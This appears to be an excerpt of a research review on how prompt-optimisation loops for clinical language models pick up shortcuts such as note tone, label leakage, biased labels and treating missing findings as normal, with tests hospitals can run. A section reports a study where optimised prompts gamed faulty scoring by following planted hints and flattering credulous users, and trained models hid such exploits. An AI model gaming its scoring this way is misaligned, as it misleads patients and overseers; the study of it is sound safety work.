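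Language models can describe patterns of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives GPT-4o labelled examples and prompts it to name superficial patterns that go with the labels, including particular words, text length and punctuation density. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a language model turned words that distinguish genuine from fake hotel reviews into general statements. From "seemed", "recently" and "definitely", it proposed that fake reviews tend to sound certain or to be vague about time. In both studies, however, the model was prompted to find patterns in the wording, whereas in a clinical loop it is prompted to write a better prompt. An optimiser model with good medical knowledge might look for a diagnosis first.

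*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest published case, a loop that searches for a short list of yes-or-no questions whose answers predict a label. A language model first extracts short phrases from every note. In each round, the loop drops one question and uses a statistical model to find which phrases best predict what the remaining questions miss. The language model proposes replacement questions based on those phrases and answers them for each note. The loop then accepts or rejects a replacement based on how well the replacement predicts labels in a random half of the records, held out from the proposal step.

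Feng and colleagues ran the loop on 1,000 heart-failure patients to improve a hospital's existing readmission model, which used laboratory results and other tabular data. On 500 further patients, adding four questions about the notes raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.70). The loop produced many alternative sets of questions. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of them, a complex medical history in 59%, scheduled follow-up appointments in 29% and "being stable at discharge" in 12%.

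When asked whether a patient was stable at discharge, the executor model could answer from blood pressure, weight and breathing, which a clinician would accept, or from a stock phrase such as "discharged in stable condition". We cannot tell from the question's wording which it uses. Finding out would require a test that changes the tone of the notes but keeps the facts. A loop could therefore come to reward tone through a question that looks clinical, without writing a rule that mentions wording.

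The loop's instructions may also have kept out more obvious questions about tone. The paper's example prompts call for phrases about diagnoses, demographics and social circumstances, and they rule out questions without clearly defined yes and no answers. A question such as "Does the doctor sound hopeful?" would probably break that rule. The absence of tone questions in this study is therefore weak evidence that loops with less restrictive instructions would avoid them.

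A loop may also gain little in score by asking about specific findings. In *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), GPT-4o mini read discharge notes and answered questions about each organ system. Three general questions, about the patient's health, risk of death and risk of readmission, predicted just as well as the organ-system questions. The model could have based its answers to the general questions on the facts in the notes, their tone or both, and the predictions alone cannot show which.

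### A tone rule in two hospitals

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 labelled discharges, 150 of them followed by readmission within 30 days. A loop compares two candidates by balanced accuracy. One is a clinical rule based on earlier admissions and blood results, and the other flags patients whose notes do not sound reassuring.

A second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same readmission rate, but its doctors fill in a template with standard phrases. The tone rule flags 10% of patients there, whether or not they will return. The template still records admissions and blood results, so the clinical rule works as before.

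| Rule and hospital | Readmitted patients flagged, of 150 | Others flagged, of 850 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, first hospital | 90 | 255 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Clinical, first hospital | 75 | 187 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Tone, second hospital | 15 | 85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Clinical, second hospital | 75 | 187 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The loop picks the tone rule because it scores one point higher in the first hospital. With only 150 readmissions, each score is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so the lead could easily be luck. But even if the lead is genuine and holds up in a test set from the same hospital, the rule is useless in the second one. (The example makes tone a stronger predictor than the Boston data suggest. What decides the outcome is the small difference between the rules, and that could occur with weaker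 rules too.)

The choice of rule also depends on the score used. In the first hospital, both rules have an F1 of 0.36, with the clinical rule higher by less than 0.001, but the clinical rule is 74% accurate and the tone rule 69%. Accuracy would still be a bad way to monitor the tone rule. In the second hospital, where the tone rule no longer works, its accuracy rises to 78% because it flags fewer people and most patients do not return.

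In practice, a loop is more likely to add a clause about tone to a clinical rule than to replace the rule. Suppose the combined rule flags anyone whom the clinical rule or the tone clause would flag, and that the two err independently. Its balanced accuracy is 0.67 in the first hospital, better than either alone, and 0.63 in the second, slightly worse than the clinical rule alone. A drop of 4 or 5 points is much harder to notice than a fall to chance, and a hospital might reasonably attribute it to a different mix of patients.

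*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger drop in a controlled experiment with X-rays. The researchers selected images so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back, and every normal patient from back to front. The trained model was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pattern. When the researchers swapped the directions, accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing, because the cue now indicated the wrong diagnosis. Templates remove the tone cue without reversing it, so the accuracy of the tone rule falls only to chance. Tone can also mislead in the opposite direction, since "patient comfortable" may describe someone receiving end-of-life care, as Martin-Loeches and Cai point out.

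Notes can also change within a single hospital. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that documentation is changing quickly as hospitals adopt ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations, and language models that summarise records. They argue that a model trained on notes written by people may be unreliable on notes written by machines. They do not measure how AI drafting affects tone. If a drafting tool used similar polite phrases for everyone, it would have the same effect as the template, and testing on older notes would not reveal the problem.

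Hospitals can watch for this without new labels by tracking the share of patients the tone rule flags. In the example, that share drops from 34.5% to 10%. A sudden change of that size, with no change in the patients, would be a good reason to suspect that the wording of the notes had changed.

Copied text is a problem even in notes written by people. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an audit in which 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied material. If a discharge note repeats a cheerful sentence from earlier in the stay, its tone reflects the patient's condition at that earlier point.

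### Other cues that raise the score

A loop could find other shortcuts in the same way. Some depend on leakage, where the record contains information that gives away the label or that would not exist yet when the hospital needs the prediction.

Leakage often comes from text written after the outcome was known or had become inevitable. Martin-Loeches and Cai consider this the main form of leakage in studies of tone, because notes about ending treatment or meeting a dying patient's family contain some of the most emotional language in the record. In one of Waudby-Smith and colleagues' sample notes, the writer calls the patient's condition "grim" and records that the family has asked for comfort care only. A rule that predicts death from such a note is accurate, but it detects a decision that doctors have already made.

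Waudby-Smith and colleagues left out notes from the last 12 hours before death. This helps, but families and doctors may make such decisions earlier. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend also reporting results with notes from the last 24 and 48 hours excluded. They acknowledge that this also removes genuine warning signs, so they prefer to check individual notes for language about decisions already made.

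Readmission labels are less exposed to this problem because doctors usually write the discharge note before the patient returns. But if the label counts planned readmissions, a note that records a booking for the next round of chemotherapy in hospital reveals the label. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (2024) gives a similar example from liver transplantation, where words such as "recommendation" and "listing" in the notes can reveal the decision the model is meant to predict. The study suggests that a team can avoid this by having the language model extract only patient characteristics. A loop that writes its own questions lacks this protection unless its instructions limit those questions to patient characteristics.

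Tests and treatments can reveal what a clinician already suspects. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals, using demographic and admission details and the items charged for on the first day. The data showed which tests doctors had ordered but not the results. The models had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission, compared with 0.95 and 0.77 for published models with access to full records, including notes and test results. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models used different hospitals, but most of the predictive power was available without any measurements of the patient's body.

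Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder. For example, doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so the order predicts a worse outcome. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour when a doctor orders a laboratory test also predicts death, sometimes better than the result does, because tests outside the usual morning round are often for patients the staff are worried about. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that sicker patients have more tests and that even the pattern of missing results may carry clinical information.

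These cues may be harder to recognise in a prompt than tone. "Answer yes if the patient had repeated troponin tests" sounds like a clinical criterion, but it depends on how readily doctors at that hospital order the test. If the emergency department began repeating the test for everyone with chest pain, the rule would flag many more patients, even though they were no sicker than patients seen before the change.

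A variable can also restate the label. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a model to identify past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. They warn that a low ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air may be too closely tied to the label, since doctors use that ratio to define the condition. In their data, the usual threshold of 300 could hardly separate the groups, because patients had to be below it for several days to enter the study, though how far below it they were could still be informative.

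Narain and colleagues argue that clinical notes reduce this risk because they were written independently of the labelling. This is doubtful in their study, because the expert who assigned the labels read the patients' notes, radiology reports and heart scans. A language model then extracted information from discharge summaries and the same kinds of report, and the researchers also had it judge from the summaries whether the patient had ARDS. Adding these answers improved performance by 8% to 10%, but some of that gain may have come from finding a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down. That is acceptable for labelling old records, but the gain is weak evidence of how well the model would warn a doctor during the illness, before anyone has written a discharge summary.

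### When tone is fair evidence

There is a good argument for letting a forecast use tone. Clinicians notice things they do not record as findings, such as how a patient moves or whether the family seems able to cope, and these impressions can affect how they write. Waudby-Smith and colleagues make this argument about nurses, who spend more time with patients than other staff do.

Clinicians' impressions predict outcomes when researchers ask for them directly. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 intensive care patients in which doctors' predictions of death within six months had an AUROC of 0.76, rising to 0.90 when the doctors felt confident. On general wards, nurses' worry alone had an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting deterioration, and adding signs of worry to a score based on vital signs raised the score's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91.

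Tone extracted from notes has added much less. In Waudby-Smith and colleagues' study of 27,477 patients, adding it to a standard severity score, sex and type of unit raised the AUROC for death within 30 days from 0.809 to 0.819. They also report an odds ratio of 0.46 for a rise of 0.1 in the tone score. The average scores of survivors and non-survivors differed by only 0.03, and for a difference of that size the odds ratio is about 0.79, a much weaker effect.

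A later study of 793,725 notes, also cited by Martin-Loeches and Cai, found that none of six methods of measuring tone improved early prediction of death in hospital. The methods typically recognised 5% to 20% of the words in a day's notes, so they may have missed much of the tone. A language model would process the whole note, but it is unclear whether it would recover more of the clinicians' judgement.

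Whether tone is fair evidence also depends on who receives the forecast. Suppose a team of nurses can telephone 50 of the 1,000 patients who went home last month. The nurses have never met these patients, so a forecast that reflects the discharging doctor's unspoken doubts gives them new information. The link with insurance would still be a concern, because the wording may reflect a patient's circumstances or a doctor's attitude as well as the risk.

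The same forecast is circular when it goes to the doctor who wrote the note. She writes cheerfully because she thinks the patient will be fine, the tool reports a low risk because the note is cheerful, and she takes this as independent confirmation. Tone is therefore least useful when she has overlooked something and needs a second opinion, because the tool repeats her mistake and makes her more confident in it.

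Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to models that learn from clinicians' actions. They propose that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first outperform one whose only inputs are those actions. They also describe how such a model can confuse a doctor. A doctor who suspects a dangerous condition may order a test and rule the condition out when the result is normal, but the model's risk estimate stays high because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find out why, which changes the pattern the model learned.

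One way round the circularity is to look for disagreement between the notes and the measurements. Martin-Loeches and Cai propose estimating the risk of deterioration over the next few hours twice, once from the notes with copied measurements removed and once from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Their score is

D = logit(risk from measurements) − logit(risk from notes)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the measurements imply a risk of 10% and the notes imply 2%, D is 1.7. If the risks are 58% and 50%, the gap is again 8 points but D is only 0.3, because the first patient's risk is five times what the notes imply and the second's is only slightly higher. A large positive value would prompt the doctor to look again at a patient whose notes sound too reassuring. It could also result from an outdated note or a faulty sensor, so Martin-Loeches and Cai want clinicians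 to review a sample of disagreements before any hospital relies on the score. So far it is only a proposal.

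## When the label and the clinician's reasoning part ways

A rule can get a perfect score by relying on the tone of the notes. The labels may also be wrong. If 5% of them are medically wrong, a rule that judges every patient correctly scores 95%, while a rule that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm, because no prompt can predict them on new records. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because a prompt can describe the pattern and so score higher on the selection and test sets too.

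### How each kind of label can mislead a loop

Chart-review labels depend on how a reviewer settles doubtful cases. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* includes a task that sorts neurology notes by type of multiple sclerosis, based only on what each note states. The options are four named types, "Not Documented" and "Unknown". Suppose a note describes ten years of relapses followed by steady decline, but names no type. A neurologist would probably conclude that the disease is secondary progressive, while the label may well be "Not Documented". If the model gives the neurologist's answer, an optimisation loop that counts it as an error could add the instruction "Do not infer the type from the course of the disease". That instruction is sensible for extracting data from records, but it would be a bad one for a tool that helps with diagnosis.

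*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a model that reads chest X-rays, although the researchers trained the model's weights instead of rewriting a prompt. The training labels and one test set, CheXpert, used the same list of 14 findings. Another test set, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used a different labelling method. Reinforcement learning raised the average F1 on CheXpert from 0.282 to 0.346 but lowered it on the NIH images from 0.299 to 0.243. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned CheXpert's labelling convention.

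The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the gain came from one finding, "lung opacity", which is missing from the NIH list. On the nine findings in both sets, the average F1 on CheXpert rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. Before any of this training, the model had scored 0.362 and 0.243, so reinforcement learning may only have undone an earlier round of training.

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that diagnosis codes are used mainly for billing and may misclassify patients. A code also exists only if the patient saw someone who recorded it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. According to the checklist, these are not relevant to predicting strokes and simply identify people who use a lot of health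 care. A loop that optimises on stroke codes could likewise learn to predict stroke in patients with many minor complaints. Its score would not drop on a test set labelled from the same codes, and people who rarely see a doctor would be classed as low risk.

Outcome labels depend partly on chance. Among patients with a 30% risk of readmission, about three in ten will return, and an optimisation loop will treat each return as an error to explain.

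Outcomes also depend on the care patients receive. Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to every heart-failure patient who goes home with swollen legs, and the visits cut these patients' one-month readmission rate from 30% to 12%. Among patients without swelling, the rate is 15%. From these data, a loop could derive the accurate rule that swollen legs predict fewer readmissions. If the hospital then used the rule to decide who gets a visit, it would withdraw visits from the patients who need them most.

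### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a misleading label involves an ordinary risk model rather than a prompt. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such score in 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

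The score predicted cost well. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A test on new cost data would therefore have raised no concern. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system reduce the care that Black patients receive. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. Leaving race out of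 the inputs had not prevented the bias, which came from the label.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was only moderately worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

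A count of chronic conditions is not a perfect label either, because it misses undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed the same data and found that, when only a stand-in label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both more accurate and fairer. Similarly, a loop that keeps adding cues to a prompt may make the output match the label more closely but reflect patients' needs less accurately.

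### When the note does not mention a symptom

A label can also include an assumption about what a note leaves out. A note that never mentions chest pain differs from one that says "no chest pain", because perhaps nobody asked. MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for calculating clinical scores from notes, treats an unmentioned finding as absent or normal. An optimisation loop that uses such labels would score higher by adding the instruction "If the note does not mention a symptom, assume the patient does not have it."

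*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) measured how much harm this assumption can do. The study used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard tools, including the HEART score for chest pain and CURB-65 for pneumonia. Each note omitted about 30% of the relevant findings at random. By design, half of the notes lacked a finding that could change the patient's risk category.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the note, marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and copied the words that supported its answer. Ordinary program code then applied the rules to work out which total scores were still possible, and asked a simulated clinician about an unknown finding only if the answer could change the category.

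For example, a HEART score of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 moderate risk. If the note supports 2 points but omits troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 points, the total could be from 2 to 4, so the program requests the result. If the note supports no points, the total cannot exceed 2, so the program doesn't request it.

The table compares this system with a version that treated missing findings as normal. Under-triage means placing a patient in a lower-risk category than the true one. The unreliable clinician was unable to answer 10% of questions and sometimes gave wrong answers.

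| | Unknown stays unknown | Missing counts as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ideal clinician | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Under-triage, ideal clinician | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Under-triage, unreliable clinician | 0.3% | 8.4% |

With the unreliable clinician, an optimisation loop that selected by accuracy would choose the version that under-triages one patient in twelve. The safer version is less accurate because it declines to answer when it cannot get a decisive fact, which the study counts as an error.

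The case for keeping "unknown" as a separate answer is stronger than the case for separating extraction from rules. A single Claude Opus 5.5 agent that did both tasks was 99.6% accurate with the ideal clinician and, like the separated system, under-triaged only 0.1% of patients. With the unreliable clinician, however, it answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the separated system never did. Saha and Edgcomb's prompt similarly required a recorded denial of suicidal thoughts before a "no", and Murin used three-state fields for discharge summaries.

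The under-triage rates come from synthetic notes with many deliberate gaps, so they should not be read as estimates for a real emergency department. But gaps are common in real records too. Of 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did.

Language models seem to make little allowance for gaps in a patient's history. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the history was cut from complete to 20% complete, the rate at which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. In one of the paper's examples, a 41-year-old woman doesn't mention that her headache peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask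 about this and sends her for routine follow-up. Several members of the team work for a company, Atman Labs.

### Testing whether a rule is clinician-faithful

A hospital can test what a rule's answers depend on by changing one thing at a time, and most of these tests need no new labels.

The most direct test for discharge notes is to rewrite each one in a more reassuring or more worried tone, keep all the clinical facts, and count how many answers change. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) ran the closest published experiment in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Across 12 small and medium-sized open models, average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the worried patient's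 and 53.1% with the other patient's.

One patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". The clinician's version puts this as "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models given that version made the right diagnosis. When the models were given the patient's own words, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

The experiment also shows that it is hard to change only the voice. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's, and most added relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added detail explained the gap, but they don't claim that voice alone caused it.

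*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, which adds one detail to a case, such as the patient's need for an interpreter, and leaves the symptoms and measurements unchanged. A hospital could similarly add "She is delighted to be going home" to 200 discharge notes. Any systematic change in the model's answers would be due to that sentence, but the test would not show whether other wording affects them.

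Another test changes a decisive finding and keeps the tone. A rule should have to pass this test as well as the previous one, because a rule that ignores tone may also ignore the medical findings. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used 1,001 intensive care notes to make more than 166,000 copies, each with one vital sign or demographic detail changed. If a patient's heart rate rises from 89 to 120, for example, the predicted risk of death should rise too. They found that models differed substantially in how consistently they responded to the changes, and that ordinary scores did not show these differences.

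However, the expected direction of change is a convention. *DeVisE* classes a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 as normal and 120 to 139 as high. By these ranges, a model should predict a higher risk of death at 125 than at 115, but few intensive care doctors would agree. An altered value can also contradict the rest of the note, for example if the heart rate is changed to 120 but the note still describes a normal pulse. Clinicians should therefore choose the changes and decide in advance how each one should affect the prediction.

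In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model itself makes the smallest realistic edit that should change the answer, then answers the edited question. In a question about a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, the model doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which is a sound reason for a different dose. In another case, it changed a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before. This is a quick way to find out which facts a model treats as decisive, but the model may choose a textbook reason that played no part in its original answer.

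A team can find out which parts of a prompt matter by deleting one line at a time and scoring the notes again. For example, Myles and colleagues attribute the fall in false alarms on MEDEC to instructions to be cautious. Scoring the notes without those instructions would show how much of the gain depends on them and how much on the medical facts in the prompt.

Testing whether a prompt line matters by deleting it takes many notes. If removing a line changes whether the answer is right on 10% of 200 notes, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.10 / 200) = 0.022, so a drop of less than about 4 points could be chance. With 30 lines to test, one or two would probably seem to matter by chance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, gives an example of such noise in which a candidate prompt gained 5.2 points on a small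 selection set, with 8 wins and 3 losses, but the gain disappeared on held-out data. Deletion can also miss a shortcut that appears in two lines, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

A team can also have the executor model cite the sentences behind each answer and compare them with those that clinicians choose. The ArchEHR-QA competition scored evidence in roughly this way. Vera Zúñiga's program also rejected any finding whose supporting quotation did not appear word for word in the note. This check catches invented quotations, but it does not show that a real quotation supports the finding or that the answer depended on it, since a model may rely on tone and then cite a blood test. Deleting the cited sentence and running the note again is a better test of whether the answer depended on it.

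Finally, a team should check whether the executor model follows the written rule. In the study by Tian and colleagues, one prompt would have flagged nearly every healthy patient if the model had taken it literally, yet it raised no false alarms. Singh and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the accuracy gap, and that this reduction came from lower accuracy with the clinician's voice, while accuracy with the patients' voices barely changed. A clinician who approved a prompt because it contained such a line would be relying on an instruction that the model mostly did not follow.

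Clinicians can measure this by applying the written rule by hand to a sample of notes and comparing their answers with the model's. Disagreements may mean that the model ignored the rule or that the rule is ambiguous. Putting the rule into program code, as Vera Zúñiga did, guarantees that the system follows it, but the model still has to read the findings. Some findings require judgement, such as the HEART score's rating of how suspicious a patient's account of chest pain is, and tone could influence how the model judges them.

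Changing what the model reads may work better than adding instructions. When Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points. A hospital could try the same with discharge notes, although the models in the study sometimes invented details when summarising.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

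*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization* (January 2026) tests for a different weakness, in which two prompts with the same meaning produce different answers. The researchers, from the company Century Health, had a language model write three paraphrases of each prompt. A note's flip rate is the share of paraphrases that change the answer the original prompt gave, so it is 0.67 if two of the three do. The prompt's flip rate is the average over all notes.

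High accuracy did not guarantee a low flip rate. With Llama 3 70B, prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates. The researchers therefore included both measures in the loop's score:

score = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

They compared this joint score with accuracy alone on three yes-or-no or multiple-choice tasks. The "applicability" task is to judge whether a patient's record contains what a clinician's request requires. The "correctness" task is to judge whether a clinician would accept a model's response to such a request. The third task is to sort multiple sclerosis notes. Each result is the average of three runs on 50 examples.

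| Task and model | Accuracy, accuracy-only loop | Accuracy, joint loop | Flip rate, accuracy-only loop | Flip rate, joint loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.827 | 0.787 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Applicability, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.633 | 0.527 | 0.309 | 0.036 |
| Applicability, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.249 | 0.242 |
| Correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.089 | 0.018 |
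| Correctness, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.229 | 0.169 |
| Correctness, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.453 | 0.262 |
| Sclerosis type, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Sclerosis type, Llama-4 Maverick | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| Sclerosis type, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.171 | 0.156 |

The joint loop had a lower flip rate in eight of the nine comparisons and lower accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 points and accuracy by 3.7. Many of the individual differences are too small to interpret with 50 examples. Both measures may also be too favourable, because the loop appears to have chosen its prompts using the same examples.

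Llama-4 Maverick's result on applicability shows the danger of rewarding stability. Its flip rate fell from 0.309 to 0.036, but its accuracy on this yes-or-no question also fell, to 0.527. Under the formula, this is a large improvement because flip rate and accuracy are weighted equally. A prompt that made the model answer yes to every note would have a flip rate of zero.

A stable prompt can also be wrong because it contains a shortcut, which paraphrases preserve along with the rest of the prompt's meaning. For example, the rule "Treat a guarded description of recovery as a sign of risk" would probably flag much the same patients in any phrasing. A low flip rate is still useful to a hospital whose staff will edit the prompt, because it suggests that small changes of wording will have little effect on the predictions.

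The same calculation could help detect reliance on tone if a team rewrote the notes instead of the prompt. The flip rate would then be the share of answers that change when a note is made more cheerful or more worried but its facts stay the same. A loop could subtract this rate from its score. The team would then need newly rewritten notes for the final test, because the loop might adapt to the rewrites it had seen.

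## What human review catches and misses

An optimisation loop produces a prompt or a set of rules, so a person can read the result and delete a bad rule before a hospital uses it. Training a model instead changes its weights, which nobody can read line by line. Review works only if the text describes what the executor model does and the reader recognises a bad rule on seeing it. There is fairly good evidence that prompts usually contain the rule the model follows, but much less evidence that clinicians recognise a bad one.

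### Prompts that describe the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty scoring. One used multiple-choice questions, half with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following the hint. In another, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the scoring rewarded agreement with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past. In the last, the model built chains of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised them. A second model graded each chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score.

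For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. They checked whether each optimised prompt described the exploit, and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. A large majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it. On all three tasks, trained models that exploited the scoring about as often mentioned it less consistently.

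One prompt for the simulated users explicitly instructs the model to look through the user's history, then debunk the idea if the user tends to consult professionals or check facts, and confirm it if the user follows advice without review. The trained models very rarely mentioned that they treated the two groups differently.

The comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the scoring without reasoning about it. Exploits that take planning, such as cheating on a programming task, usually appear in the model's reasoning. Prompts are still easier to review in practice, because a reviewer can read a prompt once, whereas the reasoning is different for every patient.

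Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the lines that described the exploit, a step they call prompt sanitisation. In general, exploitation became rarer, the faulty score fell, and the score for what they actually wanted rose.

They could calculate both scores because they had designed the fault, but a hospital usually has only the faulty score. In the invented example of two hospitals, deleting the tone clause from the combined rule would lower balanced accuracy in the first hospital, where the team measures it, and raise it slightly in the second, where the team has no labels. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to accept a lower score. If the loop continues after the deletion, it will probably add the clause again, because the clause still improves the measured score.

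Correcting the task is a more lasting remedy. Biddulph and Carroll suggest reading optimised prompts to find faults in the scoring or the data, which a team can then repair. For example, if a prompt for predicting liver transplants relied on the word "listing", the team would learn that the notes reveal the decision. It could then remove the passages that reveal it and run the optimisation again.

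### What the text leaves out

Deleting the description of an exploit did not always stop the exploit, because in a few cases the remaining lines still encouraged it indirectly. One prompt for the simulated users recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. In the multiple-choice task, where some hints took the form of a fake grading script, a prompt that introduced the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Worked examples of the unwanted behaviour could also encourage it. The exploit was still less common than before the deletion.

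Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful person to notice such lines. This seems likely for a line that recommends the word "Quantum", but a leftover line in a clinical prompt may look ordinary. Suppose a reviewer deletes "Treat a guarded description of recovery as a sign of risk" but keeps a worked example in which the note ends "We hope she will manage at home" and the answer is yes. The example could teach the executor model the same rule. The reviewer could check for this by rewriting some notes in a different tone and running the edited prompt on them.

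An optimised prompt may also not mention a behaviour that the executor model already shows without being told. An early version of the word-chain task asked the model to judge its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. Because it already avoided the criticism that cost points, the optimised prompt might never have mentioned the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid.

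The same could happen with discharge notes. If a model already predicts lower risk for cheerful notes, the optimisation loop gains nothing by adding a line about tone, so a reviewer will find no such line to delete. A hospital can check for this by testing both the starting and final prompts on notes rewritten in a different tone. If the answers change with tone under both prompts, the bias was already in the model. Adding an instruction to ignore tone may do little, since a similar instruction about the patient's voice had only a weak effect on the models in Singh and colleagues' study.

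### A clinician who named a shortcut

People without medical training can see that a model should not confirm delusions, but clinical shortcuts are harder to recognise. The best example of an expert identifying one comes from chest X-rays. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians described in ordinary language the image model they wanted. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote the training program and revised it for up to 30 rounds, keeping a change only if it improved the score on a selection set, as a prompt optimisation loop does.

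One clinician wanted a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and warned that it might rely on chest drains. Doctors often insert these tubes after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model can score well by recognising the tube. Such a model would be least useful for patients whose collapsed lung is still undiagnosed.

The X-ray collection did not record which patients had drains. The agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The agent then used the detector's output to balance the training images and to discourage the model from learning about drains. The table compares the resulting model with one built without the warning.

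| Measure | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between the model's output and drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases on images without a drain | 84% | 32% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR images | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR images | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, Nagoya images | 0.701 | 0.898 |

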